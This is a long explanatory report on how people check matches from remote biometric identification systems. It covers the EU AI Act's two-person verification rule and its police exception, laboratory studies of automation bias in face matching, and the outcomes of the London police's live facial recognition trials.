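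| Reviewers | False alerts confirmed per day | Correct alerts confirmed per day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 4 |
| Two, always agreeing (r = 1) | 10 | 4 |
| Two, partly correlated (r = 0.5) | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Two, fully independent (r = 0) | 2.5 | 3.2 |

A second reviewer who copies the first one's decision does not change the outcome. Two independent reviewers would let through only a quarter as many false alerts as one, but they would also miss almost one more wanted person a day. Real reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, even in different buildings, because they see the same blurred picture of the same lookalike. Separating them only stops them from influencing each other.

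Commission guidelines may clear this up. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged. It rewrote the list of guidelines the Commission must issue, which includes guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

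### How wide is the exception for the police?

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The only reason recital 73 gives is the "specificities" of these areas.

There are good reasons for some exception. If Anna really were a wanted murderer, police could lose her on a crowded platform while waiting for a second opinion. A rural police station may have only one trained officer on duty at night.

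But the exception depends on the purpose of the system, not on urgency. A parliament could by law declare the rule disproportionate for all police use, including searches of recorded images, where a second examiner could check the candidate list the next morning without letting anyone escape. The paragraph sets no criteria for what is disproportionate and does not limit how long an exemption lasts. A national law must still respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and data protection law, so a court could strike down a careless exemption, but probably only after someone harmed by it had sued.

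The definition of law enforcement widens the exception further. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers activities by law enforcement authorities "or on their behalf". A law enforcement authority can be any body that national law gives public powers to prevent or investigate crime. A security company that runs cameras for the police at a stadium might therefore benefit from the exception, but the same company working for the stadium's owner would need two people to confirm a match.

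The two-person rule is therefore strictest where the consequences are often mildest. A supermarket may not turn away a suspected shoplifter when only one guard has confirmed the match, but a member state could let a single officer confirm a match that leads to an arrest or affects an asylum claim. A narrower exemption would serve the police nearly as well. For example, it could waive the second check only for live alerts about people who pose an immediate danger, and require that check afterwards.

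It is also unclear what verification the law still requires when the exception applies. The exception removes the requirement for "a separate verification by at least two natural persons" but does not state that one person must still verify the match. A police force would have to infer that duty from the general duty of effective oversight, from Article 26 and from the bans on decisions based solely on the system's output.

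### Decisions that rest solely on the output

Article 5 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except when the police use it with prior authorisation for a few purposes, such as finding missing persons or suspects in serious crimes. Article 5(3) forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that is based solely on the output of such a system. Article 26(10) contains the same ban for police searches of recorded images.

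Unlike Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, these bans don't let national law authorise fully automated decisions, even with safeguards. But the Act's bans cover only decisions with adverse legal effects, while the directive also covers decisions that significantly affect someone in other ways. An arrest clearly has an adverse legal effect. A short conversation with the police in a station hall may not, though it might in a country where people must show identity papers when the police ask. The directive continues to apply, so the police have to comply with both. Neither covers a supermarket, which comes under Article 22 of the GDPR.

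The meaning of "solely" matters more. Suppose the software matches a still from a burglary with a photograph from the archive. Two officers compare the pictures, agree that they show the same man and ask a judge for an arrest warrant. One could argue that the decision does not rest solely on the output because people made it, or that it does because the file contains only the match and two opinions about the same pair of pictures.

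The wording gives some support to the second view, that police need evidence independent of the pictures before an arrest, such as a witness or the suspect's phone records. The GDPR and the directive refer to decisions based solely on automated processing, which describes how a decision is made, while the Act refers to the output, which sounds more like the evidence for the decision. But the Act does not expressly require independent evidence, and a force that relies on two officers' opinions would have a reasonable argument until the Court of Justice decides.

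### Who checked the match, and what the log shows

RBI systems must be able to record certain events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the minimum:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the results.

A regulator investigating Anna's case could therefore find out which picture triggered the alert and who looked at it, which makes it harder for an organisation to claim that "someone" checked. But the list does not include whether each person confirmed or rejected the match, when they did so, whether they could see the other's answer, or the similarity score. Without these details, a regulator could not tell a careful comparison from two clicks four seconds apart. Providers can easily record more, and a deployer that wants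 to prove the checks were separate should ask them to.

Deployers must keep any logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Anna would therefore have more time to complain than under the rules of British Transport Police, which generally deletes images from alerts within 24 hours. A shop might also hold a wrongly matched customer's picture for half a year. Data protection law could require earlier deletion, and it takes precedence over the Act here. For example, a shop could delete the picture once the time for complaints had passed and keep the names of the reviewers.

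Police must also document every search of recorded images in the relevant police file, show the record to the supervisory authorities on request and submit annual reports. They may leave out sensitive operational data, such as details that could endanger a prosecution. The annual reports could end the shortage of EU figures, but only if the authorities ask for numbers that Article 26 does not require, such as how many matches a force's reviewers rejected.

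### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14 refers to automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in their paper on the subject that the duty is still weak. It requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but does not require anyone to reduce it. A provider could probably comply by putting a warning in the manual and another on the login screen, even if operators read and believed both and went on confirming every alert.

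They also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should bear it. Automation bias arises from both the design of the software, which the provider controls, and the conditions of use, which the deployer controls. A provider can decide whether the screen shows a bright red "MATCH" before the operator has looked at the faces, but not whether the operator gets only 20 seconds per alert or the sergeant complains whenever someone rejects one.

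Enforcement is also hard. If an officer confirms a false match, the regulator would have to show that the officer relied too much on the software, rather than misjudging two similar faces. It would then have to show that this happened because the provider failed to enable awareness of this tendency, known as automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it is difficult even to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias, and that testing for compliance is likely to be complex. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards, which companies can follow to show compliance, should refer to the current state of research on the bias. That would help, but the standards are late, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the rules.

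Awareness is only one of the five abilities in paragraph 4, and Article 26 also requires deployers to provide competent staff with support. A regulator might do better to rely on these other requirements, because it is easier to prove that an operator had ten other screens to watch than to prove what the operator was aware of.

The EDPB's guidance on police use of facial recognition goes further. The final version, *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2023), predates the AI Act. According to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*, the EDPB does not consider a human in the loop a sufficient safeguard, because people are prone to bias and error. It accepts human intervention as a safeguard only if the person understands the system and its limits and can critically challenge the result. The employer must also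 organise the work to counteract automation bias. The board warns against time pressure, burdensome procedures and the fear that disagreeing with the system could harm someone's career.

This describes meaningful review better than anything in Article 14, because an inspector can check most of it by visiting the control room. The description would count against the invented station, where the operator had 20 seconds per alert, and against a force that asked for a written explanation of each rejected match but not of confirmed ones. A data protection authority could use the guidelines to argue that a police force's review was only a formality.

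### Matches across borders

Another EU law, the Prüm II Regulation of 2024, requires qualified staff to confirm facial matches by reviewing them manually, according to EUR-Lex's *Police cooperation automated search and exchange of data*, a summary in the EU's official law database. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, police forces can automatically search each other's DNA profiles, fingerprints, facial images, police records and certain vehicle registration data. According to the EUR-Lex summary, member states must make facial images of suspects and convicted persons available to each other and to Europol, the EU's police agency. They may search only in individual cases and for offences punishable by at least one year in prison.

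If a detective in Vienna searches the Spanish archive with a picture of a thief, the software returns several faces, and a trained examiner must confirm that one of them is the thief before the match counts. A 2026 EU act on the technical rules, reproduced in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, extends this manual review to requests for core data, the basic personal details behind a match. It also provides for common rules on image resolution, the ranking of candidates and repeat searches, so that police forces in different countries can interpret each other's results.

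| | AI Act, Article 14(5) | Prüm II |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | At least two | Not specified |
| Required qualities | Competence, training and authority | Qualified staff |
| What must wait for review | Any action or decision based on the match | Confirmation of the match |
| Exception for the police | Where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate | None in the official summary |

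Prüm II requires less than Article 14, since one examiner would apparently be enough, but it sets a minimum that Article 14 lacks. If Austria exempted its police from the two-person rule, someone qualified would still have to confirm a match from the Spanish archive. Police in Vienna might then have to check a match from Madrid more carefully than one from their own city, which would be hard to justify to the person in the picture. The simplest solution would be for national laws that waive the second reviewer to require at least the Prüm check.

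### Which rules apply today

The Omnibus postponed the start of the duties on high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including RBI systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus did not change the rules on real-time police use.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| No adverse legal decision based solely on real-time output, Article 5(3) | Police using live systems in publicly accessible places | 2 February 2025 |
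| Support for staff knowledge of AI, Article 4 | All providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Two people confirm each match, Article 14(5) | Providers and deployers of RBI, unless the police and border exception applies | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs that identify the reviewers, Article 12(3) | Providers of RBI | 2 December 2027 |
| Competent and trained overseers, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
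| No adverse legal decision based solely on post-remote output, Article 26(10) | Police searching recorded images | 2 December 2027 |

The only training duty in the Act that already applies to match reviewers is therefore the general one in Article 4, and the Omnibus weakened it. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient. They need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

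If a provider put a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, the date that matters is when the first unit of a type and model was put on the market, so the provider can go on selling identical units afterwards. A supermarket chain could install a 2026 model in 2029 and let a single guard act on its matches, provided the design had not changed. Software makers usually update their products often, but customers do not always install the updates, as the British police's use of Cognitec's 2020 software showed.

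The final deadline for systems intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030. The grace period covers "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers. On this wording, a police force with an unchanged search system from 2025 would not have to follow the ban in Article 26(10) until August 2030. National laws that implement the Law Enforcement Directive already restrict the decisions covered by that ban, and the ban in Article 5(3) applies to live police systems of any age.

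## How accurately can people check a match?

Most people make many mistakes when they compare photographs of strangers, and they tend to shift towards a machine's answer whether or not it is right. The laboratory evidence covers only faces and comes mainly from Australia, Britain and the United States, although an Italian experiment from 2026 modelled its task on a police system in the EU.

### Finding a person on a candidate list

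Australian passport officers look for people who apply for a second passport under another name. Software compares each new photograph with more than a million passport photographs and returns the most similar ones, and an officer checks whether any of them shows the applicant. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based an experiment on this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using lists of eight faces. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked lookalike with the applicant's previous passport photograph. The other half contained only lookalikes. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or decide that the applicant was not in the list.

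The 24 passport officers, who checked such lists as one of many tasks, got 48.1% of the lists right. A group of 48 untrained students and members of the public got 47.6%. Seven specialist facial examiners, who spend much of their working day comparing faces in detail, got 69.1%.

These scores are worse than they look, because half the lists did not include the applicant and someone who answered "nobody" every time would have scored 50%. The officers found some of the applicants, but they also chose many wrong people. The examiners chose a wrong person less often than the others did and overlooked the applicant just as often. Avoiding wrong choices is the more valuable skill in a police search, because a wrong choice puts an innocent person under suspicion.

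The officers had worked at the passport office for between two months and 26 years, and their length of service did not predict their scores. Individual scores of passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%. The 69.1% is a rough figure because it comes from only seven examiners, and the experiment cannot show whether training made them better or whether people who were already good at the task became examiners.

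In a first experiment, 36 students with unlimited time got only 45.1% of the lists right for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. The children's photographs were taken about six years apart and the adults' almost ten, so growing up apparently changes a face more than ageing does. A police force that puts missing children on its watchlist should therefore expect its reviewers to be less accurate when the photograph is old.

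People also make mistakes when the person is present. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone other than the person standing in front of them. The officer in the station hall who compares Anna with a watchlist picture does much the same task, but can also ask her name.

The Italian experiment comes closer to a police search. Italy's police use SARI Enterprise, which compares a probe with a database of more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues imitated this search with 180 untrained participants (*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, 2026). Each person studied a face for five seconds and then had up to three and a half minutes, or about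 four seconds per face, to find it among 50 others. The right face appeared in half the lists.

Participants answered correctly for 67% of the lists when the screen showed a grid of faces, 57% when it showed one face at a time, and 56% when it showed four at a time. When the right face was missing from a list, they still picked someone 28% of the time with the grid and about 40% of the time with the other two layouts. Participants had to memorise the face first, although they could call it up again beside any candidate, and many of the faces were computer-generated. An Italian police officer has the probe image at hand and is not timed, so these percentages cannot be taken as the error rate of the Italian police.

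### Why the candidates look so alike

Naser's participants did better with 50 faces than White's did with eight. The most likely explanation is that the faces came from different sources. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks as much like the applicant as the applicant's own old photograph does. A researcher who builds a test from a few hundred faces will probably not include such a person. A search of a million photographs will find about ten, enough to fill White's list of eight. Software that works well therefore leaves the reviewer to choose among the people who are hardest to rule out.

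In an earlier British test that White and colleagues describe, participants looked for a face among ten that the researchers had assembled, with photographs taken minutes apart, and made errors on about 30% of the arrays. Errors rose to more than half with lookalikes from a large database and photographs taken years apart. The longer gap between photographs explains only part of this rise, because participants also did badly on lists that did not include the person they were looking for, where the gap cannot matter.

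Similarity also seems to guide people's decisions much as it guides the software's. Across four experiments, *Understanding face matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2022) found a strong link between how alike two faces look and how accurately people judge the pair. The reviewer is therefore weakest on the pairs most likely to fool the software.

People often overestimate how well they can match unfamiliar faces because they are good at recognising faces they know. A man's sister may recognise him on a blurred recording, but a police reviewer has usually never seen him or the lookalike he might be confused with. When people judge whether two images of unfamiliar faces show the same person, they commonly get 10% to 30% of pairs wrong (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*). Individual accuracy ranges from barely better than chance to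 nearly perfect.

Poor images make the task harder still. White's passport photographs met official quality standards, but Stewart and Kukucka (2025) point out in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that pictures in criminal investigations tend to be blurred, badly lit or incomplete. Evidence on the effect of list length is mixed. Stewart and Kukucka cite research in which longer candidate lists reduced accuracy, while Naser and colleagues describe two earlier studies by one research team that compared a list of ten faces with a single pair. In one, people got 82% right with the list and 79% with the pair. In the other, they got 66% right with the list and 84% with the pair, and chose a wrong person from 37% of the lists that lacked the right one.

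Studies usually find that people are worse at matching faces of an ethnic group other than their own. White and colleagues found the opposite, with participants getting 52.3% of the lists right for non-white applicants and 48.1% for white ones. The researchers suggest that the software found closer lookalikes for white applicants because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white.

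If they are right, the difficulty of a review depends on who is in the database as well as who is reviewing. A police archive with many photographs of young men from one minority would contain closer lookalikes for a suspect from that minority, and a reviewer from another group would also have the difficulty that the older studies found. White's experiment was not designed to test this, and the comparison rests on 133 non-white faces, so it is only a reason to run a proper test.

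### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms

A few people are unusually good at recognising faces without any training. Psychologists call them super-recognisers, and some police forces look for them among their staff. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared seven of them with forensic examiners and students on a difficult set of face pairs and a candidate-list test like White's.

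| Group | Score on pairs of faces | Score on candidate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 82% | 46% |
| Forensic examiners | 90% | 69% |
| Super-recognisers | 97% | 76% |

There were so few super-recognisers that their lead over the examiners could be due to chance. Both groups clearly beat the students. Even the best group got about a quarter of the lists wrong, so a police force whose reviewers score 97% on pairs should not assume they will do as well when checking the results of an archive search.

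In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022), examiners used all of a seven-point scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. Examiners also agreed with each other more, which is a drawback where two people must confirm a match, because reviewers who think alike tend to miss the same mistakes.

Comparisons between people and algorithms quickly become outdated. When White and colleagues wrote, the leading algorithms in an American government test put the right person among the top ten candidates in 80% to 97% of searches, depending on the product, and experts still beat software on difficult pairs. White and colleagues concluded that human error would roughly halve the whole system's accuracy.

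In 2018, Jonathon Phillips of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and colleagues compared forensic examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) summarises the study as finding that the best software by then rivalled trained examiners. Many leading algorithms now get more than 99.9% right on standard sets of good photographs. The software has improved greatly since White's experiment, but there is no sign that the average reviewer has improved.

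Phillips and colleagues also found that examiners and algorithms did better in combination. The examiner and the algorithm judged the faces independently, and someone else merged their judgments, for instance by averaging them. In a match review, however, the reviewer usually sees the machine's answer before judging the faces.

### How the machine's verdict changes the reviewer's

Seeing an answer before they decide makes people more likely to agree with it, even if they try to disregard it. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann tested this with passport gates in mind. They showed students at a British university 210 pairs of faces, 15 of which showed two different people. Each pair had a coloured label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". The label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest.

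The first 30 students were told to ignore the labels. Another 30 were told that most labels were correct but some were not, so they should check each pair carefully. The table gives the share of pairs that the students judged correctly.

| Instruction | What the pair showed | Label correct | Label "unresolved" | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
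| Ignore the labels | Two people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Two people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The bottom row matters most for facial recognition, because it includes pairs that resemble false matches. Without a label from the machine, students correctly identified 69% of the pairs that showed two different people. When those pairs were wrongly labelled "same", they identified 48%. This drop still occurred when students were told to check carefully, which is roughly what a police force tells its reviewers. It was smaller when they were told to ignore the label, but it did not disappear.

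In a third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann first built up the students' trust. In the first two thirds of the test, every label was either correct or unresolved, and in the first third the students also learned after each answer whether they were right. When wrong labels appeared in the last third, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. This figure is uncertain because each of the 30 students saw only one such pair with a wrong label. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and real reviewers spend much longer with systems that are nearly always right.

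Howard and colleagues repeated the test in Maryland with a larger and more varied group. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs on paper and excluded 33 who had failed an easy check with photographs of celebrities. Some volunteers saw no verdict, while others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, which the researchers attributed to either a computer or a human.

Volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of the pairs of different people when they saw no label, 25% when the label said "same" and 17% when it said "different". The difference between the two labels is well beyond chance, but the difference between "same" and no label is less certain because the margins of error overlap slightly. It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment than the computer's. Automation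 bias in face matching may therefore be part of a wider tendency to follow any earlier decision. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already confirmed a match would be influenced in the same way.

The experiment also helps to explain what the label does. Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty, separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they demand before they say yes. If H is the share of same-person pairs that people accept, F is the share of different-person pairs that they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

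d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people tell matching faces from non-matching ones, and the criterion, c, falls as people become readier to say "same". Sensitivity was 1.39 without a label, 1.24 with "same" and 1.38 with "different", differences small enough to be chance. The criterion was clearly lower with the "same" label (0.05) than with the "different" label (0.27). The volunteers apparently still looked at the faces, but accepted less likeness as proof when the label was "same". This suggests that telling reviewers to concentrate would not help much, and it casts some doubt on a legal duty that only requires providers to help reviewers stay aware of the bias.

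Reviewers of facial recognition matches are always in the position of the volunteers who saw the "same" label, because the system only passes on pairs that it has rated as alike. Without a label, the volunteers were about 3.7 times as likely to say "yes" when the faces belonged to the same person as when they didn't (a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.19). With the "same" label, they were about 2.9 times as likely (0.72/0.25). Their confirmation was weak evidence of a match, and it was weaker when they knew the machine's answer.

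When pairs were labelled "same", Howard's volunteers rejected 75% of the different-person pairs and confirmed 72% of the same-person pairs. The careful operator at the invented station rejected 75% and confirmed 80%, about as well as ordinary people did with difficult pairs and unlimited time.

Other details on the screen can also affect people's judgments. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 Americans to act as examiners and compare a suspect's picture with three candidates, all of them presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the 98 as most similar to the suspect, but did not choose that candidate more often than the others. In another task, they randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes before. Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51% picked this man,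 26% picked a man described as having been in prison at the time of the crime, and 23% picked a man described as having served in the coast guard.

The two tasks can't be safely compared, because one used white faces and the other Black faces. Still, the effect of the criminal record alone is worrying, since candidates from a custody archive have one almost by definition. Naser and colleagues likewise found that similarity percentages did not significantly affect overall accuracy. When participants saw one face at a time from lists without the right person, wrong choices rose from 24% without percentages to 52% with percentages they were supposed to ignore. In the grid layout, wrong choices fell from 31% to 22%. With 20 people in each group, both differences could be due to chance.

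There is fairly strong evidence that a plain "same" or "different" verdict from the algorithm changes people's decisions, but the evidence about numerical scores is weak and mixed. The verdict also seems to influence people more when the faces are harder to judge. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found a stronger influence when the faces being compared included people in masks, which many passers-by and some suspects still wear.

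### People and machine against the machine alone

In experiments where people see the machine's answer before giving their own, the person and machine together are rarely more accurate than the better of the two alone. They would be if the person corrected the machine's mistakes and otherwise followed it.

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments with a simulated system whose accuracy they controlled by adding errors. Participants matched faces more accurately when they saw the system's answers, but their average accuracy never reached that of the system alone. They missed many of its errors and overruled many of its correct decisions.

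Carragher, Sturman and Hancock later reanalysed data from 101 of these participants, who judged 75.8% of the pairs correctly alone and 85.0% with the system's answers. The system itself was right for 97.6%. People who said they would rather work with a computer than with another person improved by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points for the others. In a new experiment with 160 people and a system that was right 95% of the time, those with more trust in automation again improved more. On average, participants were still less accurate than the system, but a few beat it by getting every pair right.

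Trusting an accurate system therefore improves people's overall accuracy. But in Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, people who had learned to trust the labels were misled by the wrong ones. Both results occur because people move towards the machine's answer and cannot tell when it is wrong.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 Americans 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right for 72 of the pairs (92.3%), and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% on first answers to 78.9% on final answers, still below the system's.

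Where the system was right, participants switched 1,513 of 9,288 answers (16%) from wrong to right. Where it was wrong, they switched 138 of 774 (18%) from right to wrong. People seem to have followed bad advice about as readily as good advice, and to have become more accurate overall because good advice was 12 times as common.

The system's answers helped more when people had two seconds to look at the pictures than when they had ten. Hua and colleagues also expected time pressure to make people accept more of the system's errors, but could not confirm this, perhaps because the system made only two errors in each condition. An earlier version of the experiment with an easier test produced no significant effects. Participants also had to give their final answer after the pictures had vanished, which is harder than what most control rooms require.

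In principle, even a weak reviewer should add something. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, measured Carragher and Hancock's five experiments against statistical models of collaboration. In a standard ideal case, a person and a machine make independent errors, and a rule weighs how sure each of them is. Their joint sensitivity is then

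d′ (team) = √(d′ (person)² + d′ (machine)²)

A person with a d′ of 1.39, like Howard's volunteers, gets about 76% of pairs right if half of them match and the person favours neither answer. A machine with a d′ of 2.8 gets about 92%. If their errors were independent, the two together could reach a d′ of 3.13, or about 94%, which is only a little better than the machine alone and well above what Hua's participants achieved. The true ceiling is probably lower because, as Howard and colleagues note, the same features of a face may mislead both a person and an algorithm.

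These experiments do not show that a police force should drop the reviewer. The researchers chose the accuracy figure for the machine alone, and overall accuracy counts a missed match as heavily as a false one. Some of the machine's help also came from identifying pairs that did not match, which a match reviewer never sees.

Reviewers can also dismiss correct matches. On Howard's figures, if reviewers caught 75% of false alerts and wrongly dismissed 28% of correct ones, then among the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2024–25 they would have spared seven or eight of the ten people wrongly flagged and dismissed about 580 of the 2,067 correct alerts. A wrong stop would have to be about 77 times as bad as a missed match to justify that. Reviewers would probably dismiss fewer correct alerts in practice, because Howard and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs and most correct alerts should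 be easier.

Real reviewers also meet false matches much less often than most participants in experiments do. Half the trials in White's and Hua's tests had no match to find, whereas only about one alert in 185 in the Metropolitan Police log was false. White and colleagues cite a laboratory study of identity checks in which people detected fewer mismatches when these were rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that a system's advice can help people with rare mismatches but can also bias them. When a reviewer checks a false match, however, the system has already wrongly called it a match, so its advice is wrong.

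### Matches from voice, gait or iris

The AI Act's two-person rule covers every kind of remote biometric identification, so people may also have to confirm matches based on someone's voice, walk or eyes. None of the experiments described here tested such matches, so their error rates may not apply. Howard and colleagues call the face unique among the popular biometric traits because people have a perceptual ability similar to the software's. Reviewers may have much less basis for judging matches on other traits.

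Checking a voice match is probably the closest to checking a face match. A reviewer can play two recordings and compare accent, pitch and habits of speech. Most people can recognise a friend on the telephone, but, as with faces, this is little evidence that they can match two recordings of a stranger. One recording may come from a noisy telephone line and the other from a police interview, and people sound different when they shout or have a cold. Listening is also slower than looking. A reviewer can take in several faces at a glance but needs at least ten minutes to compare a 30-second recording with 20 candidates of the same length.

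To check a gait match, the reviewer can watch two clips side by side and compare posture, stride and arm swing. Different camera angles, new shoes, a heavy bag or a sore knee can make the same person's gait look different. The clips will often also show the face, hair and clothes, which may help the reviewer reach the right answer, but a confirmation based on a similar-looking jacket would not show that the gait matched.

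An untrained person can check very little about an iris match. The software compares the fine texture of the coloured ring around the pupil, usually in infrared images. A reviewer can see whether both images are sharp, whether an eyelid covers part of the ring, and whether both show a left eye or both show a right eye. These checks can reveal a bad comparison, but if the images are good, most reviewers could not tell from the texture whether they show the same eye. A trained specialist might be able to, but a police force would need to test this with image pairs already known to match or not match.

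Until then, two people who confirm an iris match may only be confirming that the software reported one. They can still check facts around the match, such as whether the person it names was in prison that day or lives in another country. These checks are useful, but they test only whether the match is plausible, and an innocent person who happened to be nearby would pass.

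## What has happened when police officers reviewed matches?

In trials in 2018 and 2019, London police reviewed 42 matches from a live facial recognition system and stopped 14 people whom the software had misidentified. Wrong stops now seem much rarer there, probably because the software is better and the threshold for a match is higher. Recent evidence about searches of recorded images is more worrying. Inspectors reported in 2026 that some British investigators had treated a match as proof, and police in the United States have jailed people after doing the same. Almost all of this evidence comes from outside the EU.

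### Forty-two matches in London

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition in ten deployments between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six, which Fussey and Murray watched from the control room and the street. The force saw a draft of the report and chose not to reply.

The software raised an alert whenever a face scored 0.55 or more against someone on the watchlist. Officers in a control room compared the two pictures and decided, on the balance of probabilities, whether the match was credible. If they thought it was, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and asked for an identity document or scanned their fingerprints.

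The system generated 46 matches. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street teams were ready and one that repeated an earlier match of the same person. The table shows what happened to the other 42, based on Fussey and Murray's records of individual alerts.

| Deployment | Matches | Judged not credible | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
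| Stratford, first | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

The police acted on 26 matches but lost four of the people. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 (64%) were the wrong person. Nobody checked the identities behind the 16 matches the police rejected. Even if all 16 were false, the police rejected only 16 of 30 false matches (53%), excluding the four people they lost. The volunteers in Howard's laboratory test rejected 75% of the pairs that showed two different people.

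Some of the matches were also easy to reject. On 18 December, the software twice matched a passer-by with someone of the other sex, and at Romford it matched two people of different ethnicities.

At Stratford, officers accepted every match they could act on, and all of those matches were wrong. They first rejected a match midway through the third deployment, and did so more often afterwards. Their briefings may partly explain why they trusted the software early on. Senior officers told them an alert was never enough to establish identity, but one briefing described the technology as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

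### What a higher threshold would have done

Fussey and Murray recorded the similarity score of each alert in Soho and Romford, so the reviewers' decisions can be compared with the results of a stricter threshold.

| Score | Matches | Judged not credible | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or lower | 30 | 15 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Above 0.60 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

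A threshold just above 0.60 would have prevented all nine wrong stops but would also have missed two of the eight people the software correctly identified. One of those two said the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist, and the police arrested that person for a lesser offence.

This comparison makes the threshold look better than it is, because a good threshold is easy to choose once the results are known, and 37 matches is a small sample. But the comparison suggests that the reviewers spent most of their effort on alerts that the system should not have raised. The force used a threshold of 0.6 in 2024–25.

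The watchlist was another source of error, which neither a better threshold nor a better reviewer would have fixed. At Romford, the software correctly recognised someone whose case the courts had already closed. Officers stopped this person, found that the list was out of date and took no action. The same person walked past again just over an hour later and triggered another alert.

### Why officers stopped the wrong people

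Officers had little time to review matches. At Stratford, the street officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached them within seconds of the alert. Placing officers further away gave the control room longer to think but made it easier to lose people. On 17 December, the radio and tablets failed, and an officer who would normally have passed on a description ran after the person himself. It was the wrong person, and a calmer comparison of the pictures later showed important differences.

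Control room officers sometimes radioed a person's description while still deliberating over the match, so that their colleagues could start looking. Every time they did this, the police tried to stop the person, even when the control room later rejected the match. Fussey and Murray call this a presumption to intervene.

Disagreements also led to stops at Romford, where officers in the van adopted a policy that the street team should intervene if the van officers were split. This is the reverse of the AI Act's two-person rule, which requires both reviewers to confirm a match. If each of two independent reviewers wrongly confirms 25% of false matches, about 6% of false matches lead to a stop when both must confirm, compared with 44% when one is enough.

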